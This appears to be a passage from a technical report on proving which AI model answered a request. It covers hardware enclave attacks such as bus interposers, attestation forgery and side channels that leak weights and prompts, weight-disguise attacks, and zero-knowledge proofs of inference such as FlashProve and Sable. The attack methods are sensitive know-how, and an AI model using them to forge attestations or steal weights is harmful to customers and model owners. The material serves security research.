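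*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), an Ars Technica article, attributes all three attacks to the processors' use of deterministic encryption, which turns the same data into the same encrypted bytes every time. If a program writes the number 7 to one address twice, an observer sees identical bytes both times. The observer can't decrypt them but knows that the value repeated, and someone who also knows the program can sometimes infer the value. SGX on older desktop chips avoided this weakness but protected only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte, and told the researchers that no update can change the encryption on existing chips.

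The WireTap team, quoted in *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, say their method cannot decrypt arbitrary memory. Cryptographic keys are vulnerable because the signing program handles a small set of predictable values. A file of weights has very few repeats, so an observer probably couldn't read it off the bus this way. It would be easier to forge an attestation and ask the key server for the key that decrypts the weights.

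### What TEE.fail did to AMD and NVIDIA

Chuang's team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a standard cryptography program, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists SEV-SNP attestation keys among those extracted in the TEE.fail attack, but the team mentions only keys that belonged to software inside the virtual machine, so the attack may not have exposed AMD's attestation key.

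Chuang's team extracted keys from OpenSSL, and Duddu's faster design signs every answer with the same kind of software key. A provider who obtained that key could sign answers from any model, and the attestation behind the key would remain genuine.

The group presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting NVIDIA's keys. A GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running in confidential mode, but the verifier relies on the main processor's TDX report to confirm that this GPU is doing the work. Forging the TDX report can therefore hide that the work is running elsewhere. The group used this to run two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, without any protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. A provider could use the same method to serve a cheap model under an expensive model's name.

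### Forging reports without opening the machine

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates a successor attack that forges SEV-SNP attestations using software alone, without soldering. The attacker must control the server's operating system and be able to replace its firmware, which an administrator can do remotely. The attack works on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

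AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a flaw in old firmware would not compromise newer versions. Each chip holds a secret seed and derives the firmware's signing key by hashing that seed repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer versions. In simplified form, version 200 gets a key hashed 55 times, and version 150 gets one hashed 105 times. Hashing the version 200 key 50 more times produces the version 150 key, but nobody can reverse a hash, so a key from old firmware cannot be used to impersonate newer firmware.

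Shen and Qin extracted the seed itself, from which they can compute the key for every version. After researchers found several other flaws in AMD's firmware and processor code in 2025 and 2026, AMD released updates that raise the version number, so that verifiers can refuse machines that lack the fix. But an operator with the seed can run the vulnerable version and attest to the fixed one.

The attack's first step used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details, and AMD published a security notice about it in May 2026. The second step extracted the seed. AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need to act on it, because the attacker must first exploit the older vulnerability. This is a weak answer, since AMD introduced the versioned keys to keep attestation reliable when an attacker can exploit old firmware. Verifiers can protect themselves by refusing Milan processors,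 but customers who rely on a cloud's default settings may not know which processor generation they are on.

### What a program reveals while it runs

An attacker can sometimes learn a program's secrets through side channels, which are side effects such as how long the program takes or which parts of memory it uses. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, used a side channel to recover a neural network's weights from an SGX enclave. They assumed an attacker who has full administrative control of the computer but no physical access, and who knows the program's code and the network's architecture.

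The leak came from the activation function, which a network applies to each weighted sum of its inputs. Many such functions calculate an exponential, and the usual software takes different paths for very large, very small and ordinary numbers. The operating system can detect which path the program took, though not the number itself. From this the team recovered every weight and bias (a constant added to the sum) in the first layer of a small network with 11 inputs. After some calibration, about 20 runs per weight gave an average error below 1%, and 55 runs gave more than five correct decimal places. For deeper layers they recovered only some of the parameters, and only under certain conditions.

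Spielman and colleagues point out that language models use functions of the same family. Applying the attack to a language model would be much harder, though. The attack requires finely adjusted numbers as input, and a language model accepts only whole tokens, which also stops the older query attacks. Large models also do most of their arithmetic on a GPU, where the operating system cannot observe each step in this way. A provider running a small predictive model in an enclave has more reason to worry, and Intel leaves it to developers to write software whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets.

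The published leak for language models exposes prompts. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the host software managing a TDX virtual machine can reconstruct what users typed. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table, and the host can observe which parts of the table it reads. Protecting the GPU doesn't prevent this, because the tokenizer finishes before the GPU starts. All three generations of Intel server processors tested were vulnerable. A provider's hidden system prompt normally goes through the same tokenizer, so a cloud company could probably read that too.

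In April 2026 Intel responded to *TDXRay* (2026) by saying that developers can prevent such leaks in software by following the company's guidance. The researchers agree that a fix is possible, and wrote a tokenizer for Llama 3.2 that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the text is, with a slowdown they call acceptable.

The table shows what each attack obtained and what still holds if an attacker has only that attack.

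| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Server's motherboard | Protected data on SGX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 | Protection on DDR5 servers |
| WireTap | Server's motherboard | SGX attestation key on DDR4 servers | TDX, AMD and NVIDIA attestations |
| TEE.fail | Server's motherboard | SGX and TDX attestation keys; software keys inside SEV-SNP; a borrowed NVIDIA attestation | NVIDIA's signature, as proof that such a GPU exists somewhere |
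| Shen and Qin | Control of the server's software and firmware | Seed for every attestation key of an EPYC Milan chip | Attestations from Intel chips and other AMD generations |
| Spielman and colleagues | Control of the operating system | First-layer weights of a small network in SGX | The attestation, and most of the deeper weights |
| TDXRay | Control of the host software | Users' prompts in TDX virtual machines | The attestation and the weights |

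### Weights inside the GPU

Even in confidential mode, a GPU keeps the weights unencrypted in its own memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the chip reads the weights for every token, and decrypting them each time would be too slow. The chip controls which software may read that memory, but someone who could physically probe the memory or bypass the firmware's checks could still copy the weights.

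Most of the demonstrated attacks that Jain's team cite were on unprotected systems. Hermes, for example, rebuilt neural networks exactly by recording the traffic between the main processor and the GPU, which confidential mode encrypts. Jain's team believe most inference still runs without confidential mode, so these attacks probably matter more for now. Their defence scatters the weights around the GPU's memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They say this makes theft harder but does not guarantee secrecy.

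An attacker near a chip can also measure its power consumption or the radio waves it gives off. Engineers have long recovered cryptographic keys this way, but models are harder to extract. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that nobody had extracted every layer of a realistically deep model from an edge device, a small computer such as a camera or phone. The standard method needs highly varied data, but the data tends to vary less as it moves through the layers. *Kraken* (2026) reports a proof of concept that detected signals related to a language model's weights at some distance from the chip, which falls far short of recovering the model.

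### Disguised weights on an ordinary GPU

Some designs keep only a small part of the work inside the protected area. They suit a company that wants to run its private model on customers' devices, most of which lack a GPU with a confidential mode. The main processor disguises the weights and sends them to the GPU, which does the multiplication. The main processor then corrects the result. This is worthwhile only if disguising the weights and correcting the result take much less work than the multiplication.

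The disguises that added little computation revealed too much about the weights. Most of them rescaled the columns of each table of weights and shuffled their order. Rescaling changes a column's numbers but not its direction, as when (3, 4) is doubled to (6, 8). Many private models are adapted from public ones, and the adaptation changes each column's direction only a little. In 2025 Wang and colleagues published ArrowMatch, an attack that matches the disguised columns to the public model's by comparing their directions. The attacker then estimates the columns' lengths using some of the private model's answers. Five widely used disguises were vulnerable to the attack.

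Wang's team proposed a replacement called ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret mask to each column. If the mask is (1, −1), the doubled column (6, 8) plus five times the mask becomes (11, 3), which points in a different direction. The main processor knows the mask and can undo its effect with little computation. Wang's team reported that ArrowMatch did little better against ArrowCloak than an attacker who could only query the model.

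In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. ArrowCloak moves every column of the weight table along the same line, which can be found from the whole table but not from one column. Using only the public model and the disguised weights, with no queries, the attack identified 99.92% to 100% of the hidden column positions in six tests. The reconstructed classification models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed from the originals' by at most 1.59 percentage points. A reconstructed image-segmentation model agreed with its original on 98.35% of its output.

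Wang's team gave a mathematical argument that undoing ArrowCloak's disguise amounts to solving learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers consider hard and use to build encryption. Proving this requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Liu and colleagues found that Wang's team had instead rewritten ArrowCloak's own equation to look like the hard problem. The equation also no longer held once its numbers were rounded to integers, and its values did not follow the random distributions that make the problem hard.

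More masks weaken the attack but add work inside the protected area. Liu's team tried between 64 and 512 masks on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The stolen copy agreed with the original 95.53% of the time with 64 masks and 48.05% of the time with 512. The team stresses that the attack still found 99.98% of the column positions with 512 masks. But random guessing between two answers would also agree about half the time, so the attacker gained nothing useful. In a layer with 768 columns, handling 512 masks inside the protected area takes at least two-thirds of the multiplication that the design was supposed to hand to the GPU.

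The attack needs a closely related public model for comparison, so a developer that trained its model from scratch and published no earlier version is less exposed. Such attacks mainly threaten companies whose product is an adapted open model, and they affect secrecy more than proof. An attestation from the protected area remains genuine after a thief has copied the weights, but it shows that the answer is correct only if the protected area also checks the GPU's arithmetic, as Veriattn does.

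### Do physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD don't consider the memory-bus attacks to be flaws in their products. Intel's response to the TEE.fail attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the research did not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies designed these systems for data centres whose operators keep strangers away from the machines. The systems protect mainly against malicious software and some simpler physical attacks, such as reading the memory of a stolen computer.

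Chuang and colleagues accept that physical attacks are officially out of scope. They object that many customers use the technology so that they won't have to trust the operator, who has physical access. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* blames both exaggerated promises by the companies selling these services and misconceptions among their users. The manufacturers' position is consistent, but the critics are right that it rules out one of the technology's most attractive uses.

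Flashbots, a company that builds blockchain software on TDX, replied that TEE.fail had attacked a laboratory copy of the company's system, and that the live system already guards against physical attacks by restricting where operators may run the machines. That is a fair defence, but it means that customers are trusting the location as well as the chip. Flashbots acknowledges in another article that an ordinary attestation looks the same whether the server is in a large cloud company's data centre or a garage.

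*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the server's location to the evidence. Many servers contain a second security chip, a trusted platform module, which can sign its own record of how the machine started. The cloud company certifies this chip. The verifier checks the module's signature alongside the processor's and confirms that both describe the same machine, so an operator can't secretly move the work to a server at home. The team, mostly at Flashbots, built a version for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. AMD's processors currently lack a measurement that the design needs.

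This makes the cloud company a trusted party. Rezabek's team argue that a cloud company would lose more by being caught tampering with its own servers than it could gain from tampering. That is a reasonable assumption about a large cloud company hosting a blockchain program, but it is less reassuring when tampering could expose the weights of a leading AI model, or when a government can order the company to cooperate. An employee with access to the servers could also tamper with them without the company's knowledge.

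### Whose machine it is

A stranger with an interposer poses little risk to a developer that runs its model on its own guarded machines. Confidential hardware then serves as a second barrier, useful mainly if a hacker gets into the server software. The developer's key server should still accept only chips on a list of those known to be in its building, or a thief could use a key from another server. Chuang's team recommend this kind of list and report that several blockchain projects are building one.

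A developer that rents machines relies on the cloud company's guards and staff. The location check helps by stopping anyone from moving the model to a less protected place. The developer can also refuse hardware, such as Milan, that has known software-only attacks, and can fix the tokenizer. The remaining risk to the weights then comes from people the cloud company lets into the building.

Neither measure helps when the suspected cheater owns the machine. The provider's guards would not stop the provider itself. A list of approved chips would include the provider's own chips, and a location check would correctly place them in the provider's own data centre. The provider could open one of its servers, extract the key and sign false statements that its best model wrote answers that came from a smaller, cheaper one. The equipment costs less than $1,000, which a provider with heavy traffic could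 quickly recover by serving the smaller model.

A large company that faked attestations would need several employees to keep the secret, and discovery would be very damaging, so a well-known developer's attestations still give its customers some assurance. They also remain useful evidence against an outside intruder who has replaced the model without the company's knowledge. An obscure reseller has less to lose and needs fewer accomplices. Customers who distrust a reseller could ask it to run the model in a well-known cloud and prove the location. Governments checking each other's data centres have no neutral host, and would need something like the guarded facility that Cankaya proposes.

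## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Attested hardware gives its weakest evidence when the provider itself is the suspect, because a provider that owns its servers can open one and take the signing key. A cryptographic proof avoids this problem because its validity doesn't depend on whose machine produced it. The provider sends the proof, a file of numbers, along with the answer, and an ordinary computer can check it without the weights. Nobody knows a feasible way to make a proof that passes for an answer the committed model would not have given.

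These proofs take a lot of computation. FlashProve, which Song calls the most efficient system of its kind, takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time to prove an answer as the model takes to compute it, according to Constantin. The proofs also apply to an integer model, a version of the original in exact whole-number arithmetic that doesn't always choose the same words.

The provider converts the model into an integer model and publishes a commitment to its weights. It does this only once. For each answer, it runs the integer model over the request and the answer together, which takes a single pass because the text is already complete. It keeps the intermediate values and writes the run as a huge set of equations, which can all hold only if every step is correct. It then condenses a proof that they all hold into one file. The customer's computer checks the file against the commitment, the request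 and the answer.

### Writing the run as equations

Whether an equation in a proof is true can't depend on the machine, but ordinary model arithmetic rounds differently on different chips. An integer model avoids this problem by defining each rounding step exactly. *Sable* uses integer models in which every weight is a whole number between −127 and 127, and each column of weights shares a power-of-two scale. The values passed between layers are whole numbers of up to 24 bits.

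A proof can verify a rounding step by checking that a number falls within a fixed range. Suppose the model divides 1,000 by 64 and rounds to the nearest whole number, and the provider records the result as 16. Adding half of 64 to 1,000 and subtracting 64 × 16 leaves 8, which is between 0 and 63, so the result is correct. A result of 15 would leave 72 and 17 would leave −56, so only 16 passes.

Small numbers make proofs faster to produce, so *Sable* does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2,130,706,433, which means numbers wrap around to zero when they reach it. For example, 130,050 × 16,384 is 2,130,739,200, which is 32,767 past the prime, so a dishonest provider could claim the product is 32,767 and the equation would still hold. To prevent this, the proof also limits the size of the numbers in each equation so that none can exceed the prime.

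### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a verifier would need the weights and a lot of computation to repeat it. Sumcheck, a method from 1992, lets the verifier use a few random numbers to check a matrix product instead of repeating the multiplication.

Suppose two tokens enter a layer, each described by two numbers. The input table has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the secret weight table has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Multiplying the tables gives outputs with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier wants to know that these outputs are right.

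The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and uses them to blend each table. It uses the 3 to blend rows, multiplying the first row by 1 − 3 = −2 and the second by 3, then adding. It uses the 2 to blend columns in the same way, with multipliers −1 and 2. Blending the outputs both ways gives a single number, 121. Blending the rows of the inputs gives (7, 8), and blending the columns of the weights gives (7, 9). If the outputs are right, 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 must equal 121, and it does.

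The provider must now convince the verifier of that sum without disclosing the numbers in it. It treats the two terms as values of one formula, (7 + *x*)(7 + 2*x*), which equals 49 when *x* is 0 and 72 when *x* is 1. It expands the formula and sends 49 + 21*x* + 2*x*². The verifier checks that 49 + 72 = 121, picks a random value of *x*, say 5, and calculates that the formula gives 204. The provider then says that 204 is 12 × 17, where 12 is a blend of all four inputs and 17 of all four weights.

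The verifier can check the 17 against the commitment. The 12 is a blend of the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so it becomes the number to check in that layer. The proof continues backwards this way until it reaches the tokens, which the verifier already knows.

If the provider had changed the 50 in the outputs to 51, the blend would be 127, and the provider would have to send a false formula whose two values add up to 127. The false formula can match the true one at no more than two values of *x*, and the provider has to send it before learning which value the verifier will pick. *Sable* draws such numbers from about 2 × 10^37 possibilities, so the two formulas would almost certainly disagree at the chosen value. To hide the mismatch, the provider would need a false 12 or 17, which the later checks would expose.

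In this tiny example, the check takes more work than the multiplication. But multiplying two tables with 5,120 rows and columns, the width of one model in *Sable*'s tests, takes 134 billion steps, while the verifier follows 13 rounds of the kind just described. FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks for each request, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*.

The provider can generate the random numbers itself, without the customer being online. It gets each one by hashing everything it has written so far, so it cannot know the number before it has fixed the formula. The customer's computer repeats the hashing to check that the provider used the right numbers. A cheating provider can still change something harmless and hash again to try for a more favorable number, so the chance of success on each attempt must be so small that even an enormous number of attempts would not help.

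### Linking the proof to the committed weights

The provider still has to show that 17 is the right combination of the weights it committed to. A plain Merkle tree over the weights is not enough, because random checks would probably miss a few altered weights out of billions. Hash-based systems such as FlashProve and *Sable* therefore expand the list of weights with a Reed–Solomon code before hashing it.

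Suppose the list contains only the numbers 3 and 5. They define the line 3 + 2*x*, whose values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the provider commits to all four values. Any other pair of numbers defines a different line, which matches the first at no more than one of the four points. Changing a single weight therefore changes most of the stretched list, so opening a few random entries is likely to reveal the change.

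The provider computes the blend by repeatedly halving the list, using the verifier's random numbers, until one number remains. The verifier opens random places to check each halving. Each of *Sable*'s proofs opens every column of weights at 153 places.

### Looking up the steps that are not multiplication

Between matrix multiplications, a model applies functions that no short equation describes. One common activation function, SiLU, multiplies a number by a fraction that depends on an exponential. It maps 0, 1 and 2 to about 0, 0.73 and 1.76. An integer model that counts in hundredths maps 0, 100 and 200 to 0, 73 and 176. The designers list every allowed input with its output in a public table, and the provider must prove that each pair in its run appears there.

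The proof checks all the pairs together. A random multiplier, say 3, turns each row of the table into one number by adding three times the output to the input. The three rows become 0, 319 and 728. Suppose the run used the second row twice and the third row once. The provider commits to these counts before another random number, say 1,000, is chosen. Each lookup then contributes 1 divided by the difference between 1,000 and its row's number, so the run's lookups total 1/681 + 1/681 + 1/272. Multiplying each table row's fraction by its count and adding the results gives the same total.

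If the provider had used 80 as the output for 100, that lookup would have become 340 and contributed 1/660, which matches no term from the table. The provider could not have adjusted the counts to compensate, because it had to fix them before learning the second random number.

*Sable* uses a single lookup table of 67 million rows for both its functions and the size limits on its numbers. Proving one text of 4,096 tokens takes about 108 billion lookups.

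### Hiding the weights

The sumcheck example is not yet zero-knowledge. The verifier learned that the blend of the weights was 17, which means that 4 times the first weight, minus 8 times the second, minus 5 times the third, plus 10 times the fourth equals 17. Four proofs with different random numbers would give four such equations, enough to solve for all four weights.

The provider prevents this by using a random number, called a mask, to hide each number it discloses. Before the check begins, it commits to a second, random sum of the same form as the real one and states its total. The verifier picks a random multiplier for combining the two sums, and the provider proves the combined sum. Every formula the verifier sees is then a real formula plus a random one, so it reveals nothing about the real one, and the check still catches a false total as before. Random values mixed into the commitment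 protect the places the verifier opens, although in FlashProve they protect the weights for only a limited number of proofs.

Masks must be fresh and unpredictable. If a provider's program reused one by mistake, a customer could cancel it out by subtracting one proof from another. The proofs would still pass every check, so the customer would have no reason to notice the reuse, and the provider might not either.

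FlashProve is a zkSNARK, short for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means the proof is small and quick to check compared with the computation, and "non-interactive" means the prover sends a single file, with no further messages between prover and verifier. An "argument" is a proof that only a prover with impossibly large computing power could fake.

### From 13 billion to 400 billion parameters

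The first proofs of inference covered small image-recognition networks. In 2024 zkLLM extended them to language models, and *Sable* credits it with proving models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per inference. It used sumcheck for the matrix products, lookup tables for the other functions, and a special method for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. Its proofs were short, but it did its arithmetic with very large numbers, which is slow. *Sable*'s prover takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token.

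zkLLM's commitment relies on elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. FlashProve relies only on hash functions, which Razzaq reports Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers. Hash-based proofs are larger, but a verifier could go on trusting them after such a machine existed.

Before FlashProve, one system, VerInf, had proved a run of Llama 4 Maverick, the model Anthropic used for its tests. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) reports that VerInf took about 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens. The proof filled 93.6 gigabytes, and checking it took 17.7 hours.

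### What FlashProve costs

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Roy Rinberg, listed first on Anthropic's announcement, also led the work on detecting weight theft by re-running answers. Committing to Maverick's weights takes about 39 minutes, which is negligible when spread over the millions of requests the commitment covers.

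Maverick is a mixture of experts, and only about 16 billion of its weights take part in computing any one token. FlashProve's work grows with that number rather than with the total number of weights. The 4-bit weights take up 232 gigabytes, but an H100 GPU has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the program loads them onto the GPU in pieces from the host computer's memory.

Razzaq gives the speed for three batch sizes. FlashProve accepts requests of up to 1,024 tokens, and the GPU time for a request of that length follows from these speeds.

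| Requests proved together | Tokens per second | GPU time per request | Time until the batch is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 58.8 seconds | 59 seconds |
| 24 | 111.23 | 9.2 seconds | 3.7 minutes |
| 64 (unreliable on an 80-gigabyte GPU) | 123.31 | 8.3 seconds | 8.9 minutes |

The figure of 110 tokens a second therefore applies only to batches. Proving a request immediately takes the provider more than six times as much GPU time as proving it in a batch with 23 others, which the customer would have to wait for.

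Pogorelec puts the overhead at about 72 times ordinary inference per GPU, and about 94 times at the heaviest load the team tested. At those ratios, a request that takes 9.2 seconds to prove would take 0.10 to 0.13 seconds of ordinary inference. To prove every answer, a provider would need 72 to 94 GPUs making proofs for each GPU serving customers. Proving one answer in a thousand would add only 7% to 9% to its GPU use.

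A customer may need proofs for only a small sample of answers. If a provider used a different model for one in ten answers, checking 44 at random would very probably expose the substitution, and proving those 44 takes about seven minutes of GPU time. FlashProve makes its proofs after the answers are finished, so the customer can choose which ones to check after receiving them.

Checking a proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one, so an ordinary laptop should be almost as fast as a server. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for the text of a 1,024-token request. That is manageable for someone who downloads proofs for only a sample of replies, but it is a lot of data for a phone that checks every reply.

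杨 reports a speed-up of 5,500 times over earlier methods, which is close to the ratio of VerInf's 14.3 hours to FlashProve's 9.2 seconds. If FlashProve proves one request at a time, the ratio falls to about 900. Part of the difference comes from hardware, because VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine from NVIDIA. 智东西 cautions that the two tests also set up the proof differently. FlashProve is much faster by either ratio, but these numbers don't show how much of the gain comes from its design.

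### What a computer has checked

Proof systems are complicated, and a small mistake could let false proofs through. Claude did much of the work on FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team wanted machine-checked guarantees partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team wrote the guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. 杨 counts nearly 400 megabytes of Lean files, which make up 95.2% of the published code.

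The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means that an honest provider's proof passes, and soundness means that a false statement passes with only negligible probability. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. According to Pogorelec, the fast C++ verifier for daily use agreed with the slow one on every test proof. This is good evidence that the fast verifier is correct, but no theorem covers it. A customer could run the slow verifier to settle a dispute.

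Nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. Its errors mainly put the owner of the weights at risk, because a sound verifier protects customers by rejecting false proofs however they were made. The program also generates the masks, and the zero-knowledge theorem applies only if those masks are properly random. A faulty program could therefore leak weights while its proofs continued to pass.

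People also have to check that the Lean statements mean what readers think they mean and match the paper and the running code. Anthropic provides a visual tool to help with this.

### How far the integer model differs from the original

A valid proof shows what the integer model would have answered, but customers pay for the original model, and the two sometimes choose different tokens. *Sable* reports that the most likely next token in FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another.

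If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing between the 16-bit and integer models, ten tokens in a row would all match about half the time, and 100 tokens less than once in a thousand. A provider that served the 16-bit model could therefore almost never prove a long answer by showing that the integer model would have written exactly the same text. The true figures are probably somewhat better, because models tend to assign higher probability to their own text than to an encyclopedia's, but differences would still be too common to ignore. When Ortega-Fernandez's team re-ran models in ordinary arithmetic, at most 1.75% of honest tokens differed from the expected ones.

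Part of the gap comes from the 4-bit weights the FlashProve team started with, and any service that uses 4-bit weights has a similar gap. Converting the model to whole numbers adds to it. The published results don't separate the two effects, and the team ran no standard tests of the integer model's ability, so customers cannot tell whether its answers are worse or only worded differently.

A provider can deal with the mismatch by serving the integer model. Customers would then get exactly the model the proof describes, but the provider would have to replace software it has spent years optimizing. Alternatively, it can keep serving the original model and prove something weaker, for example that each token in the answer is plausible under the integer model. FlashProve has an optional mode of this kind, while its default proof covers a single token. The weaker proof lets the provider keep its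 usual software but makes it easier for a substitute model to pass.

### Proving the whole reply exactly

*Sable* requires the provider to serve the integer model. Its proof then covers the entire reply bit for bit, including every generated token, the random draws and where the reply stops. The system comes from the company MoonMath.ai, and its November 2026 paper gives results for three open Qwen models.

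The largest comparison that the two systems allow is between their main test models, although the models and the GPUs both differ.

| | FlashProve | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 16 billion active weights | Qwen2.5-32B, all 32 billion weights active |
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| GPU time per 1,024 tokens | 9.2 seconds, in a batch of 24 | 23 seconds, in one text of 4,096 |
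| Proof size | 18.78 megabytes for 1,024 tokens | About 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Positions where the preferred token differs from the 16-bit model's | 6.8% and 9.4% | 13.7% |
| Proof hides the weights | Yes | No |

*Sable*'s integer model strays further from its original, but the paper gives more evidence of how this affects quality. On Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had a perplexity 8.3% higher than the original's, meaning it predicted real text slightly less well. For two newer models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the integer versions came within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model's wording can therefore change often without the model becoming much worse at its tasks.

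About a third of the accuracy gap for Qwen2.5-32B came from rounding two sets of numbers inside the attention calculation to 8 bits. For the two Qwen3 models, a better choice of scale for those numbers removed 53% and 23% of the perplexity gap without making the proofs larger or slower.

Exactness also means that some requests cannot be proved. If a value inside the model leaves the range the equations allow, the integer model has no defined result, and an honest provider has to stop. To make this rarer, the conversion program runs every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a text and widens any range that is too narrow.

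Long texts are difficult for both systems. Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. *Sable* took 398 seconds for one text of 16,384 tokens, but 253 seconds for the same number of tokens split into four separate texts of 4,096. A text of 32,000 tokens exhausted the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory. Requests that include long documents or a lot of code can be even longer.

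A 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents if the GPU rents for $2.50 an hour. The proof takes 50 times as long as running the integer model in *Sable*'s own serving program, and about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit version in SGLang. SGLang took 0.46 seconds to read the 4,096 tokens and about 0.6 seconds to write 15 more. The proof takes about 200 times as long as the reading alone.

These ratios therefore depend heavily on the proportion of reading to writing. Song describes FlashProve's baseline as the time to read the text. If that is right, the figure of 70 to 95 probably overstates the overhead for requests with long answers, because writing uses a GPU less efficiently than reading.

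*Sable*'s proofs are also too large to send with every reply, and they reveal values from inside the model. The developers plan to fix both problems with a second proof that a verifier would accept the first. The customer would receive only the second proof, which would be much smaller and would hide the weights. They have built the part that proves the verifier's hashing and estimate that it would add about 5.5 seconds to a 92.5-second proof. They have not yet built the rest of the second proof or the masks that would make it zero-knowledge.

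### Proving random parts of the original run

FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, does not use the integer model. Song argues that a provider should be able to prove what its servers actually did, in their usual floating-point arithmetic and with the usual shortcuts for speed. Despite its name, the project is Song's own, not Anthropic's.

While the model answers, the serving software records the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation. Afterwards the provider commits to this record, and random numbers select some of the blocks to check, favoring those that take more computation. For each selected block, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is close enough. If the exact result is 2.500 and the chip's rounding could move it by at most 0.005, a recorded output of 2.503 passes, while 2.560, which might come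 from weights rounded to fewer bits, fails. Every check starts from recorded inputs, so small errors don't build up from one block to the next.

The number of blocks to check depends on how much cheating the verifier will tolerate. With the default setting, if at least half of the provider's computation is bad, it has at most an even chance of passing each check, and so at most a 1 in 2^105 chance of passing 105 independent checks. The provider generates its own random numbers by hashing, so it can retry until it gets a favorable selection. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, which raises the total chance of success to at most 1 in 2^41. The design applies 105 checks to each of three groups, and a stricter limit on cheating requires more checks.

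| Bad share that the proof is designed to catch | Checks needed | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6 |

At the default threshold, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still have its proofs accepted. Song considers this tolerable because the common ways of saving money affect much more than half of the computation. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong. In Song's measurements, rounding the weights made 68.1% of blocks fail, and 100% under a rule that also counts faults in connected blocks against each block. A provider that mixed two models token by token would have to keep both in memory and could save at most half the cost. This argument is reasonable for today's cheats, but a provider that knows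 the threshold has an incentive to look for one that stays just below it.

Honest providers seem to pass reliably. Song compared the rounding errors in recorded runs of five models with the allowed limits, and none of about 1.85 million matrix-multiplication blocks exceeded them.

The measured proofs are much less impressive. Song's proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time and filled 8 megabytes. FlashProve needs 59 seconds for an unbatched request to a model with about 27 times as many active weights. Song's proof also used a setting that takes less compute, with 153 checks, which is safe only if the random numbers come from outside the provider. For Qwen3-4B, Song has tested only a development setting with a handful of checks. A test on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B took 1.49 seconds, but covered only one part of the full claim and disclosed the pieces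 of weights it used.

Checking only chosen blocks should help most with very large models, because the proving work depends on the parts checked rather than the whole model. Nobody has yet measured this on a model of Maverick's size. Song has machine-checked much of the protocol in Lean, but has not yet proved that the fastest version, which made the 450-second proof, is zero-knowledge. A provider using that version therefore couldn't yet be sure that its weights would stay secret.

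## Weights revealed by the proofs themselves

One way to prove that 8,633 is not prime is to show that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Anyone can check this proof with one multiplication, but it reveals both factors, so it doesn't work if the prover needs to keep them secret. Correctness protects the verifier from a dishonest prover and a short proof saves the verifier time, but only zero knowledge limits what the verifier learns. A proof system can produce correct, short proofs without being zero-knowledge.

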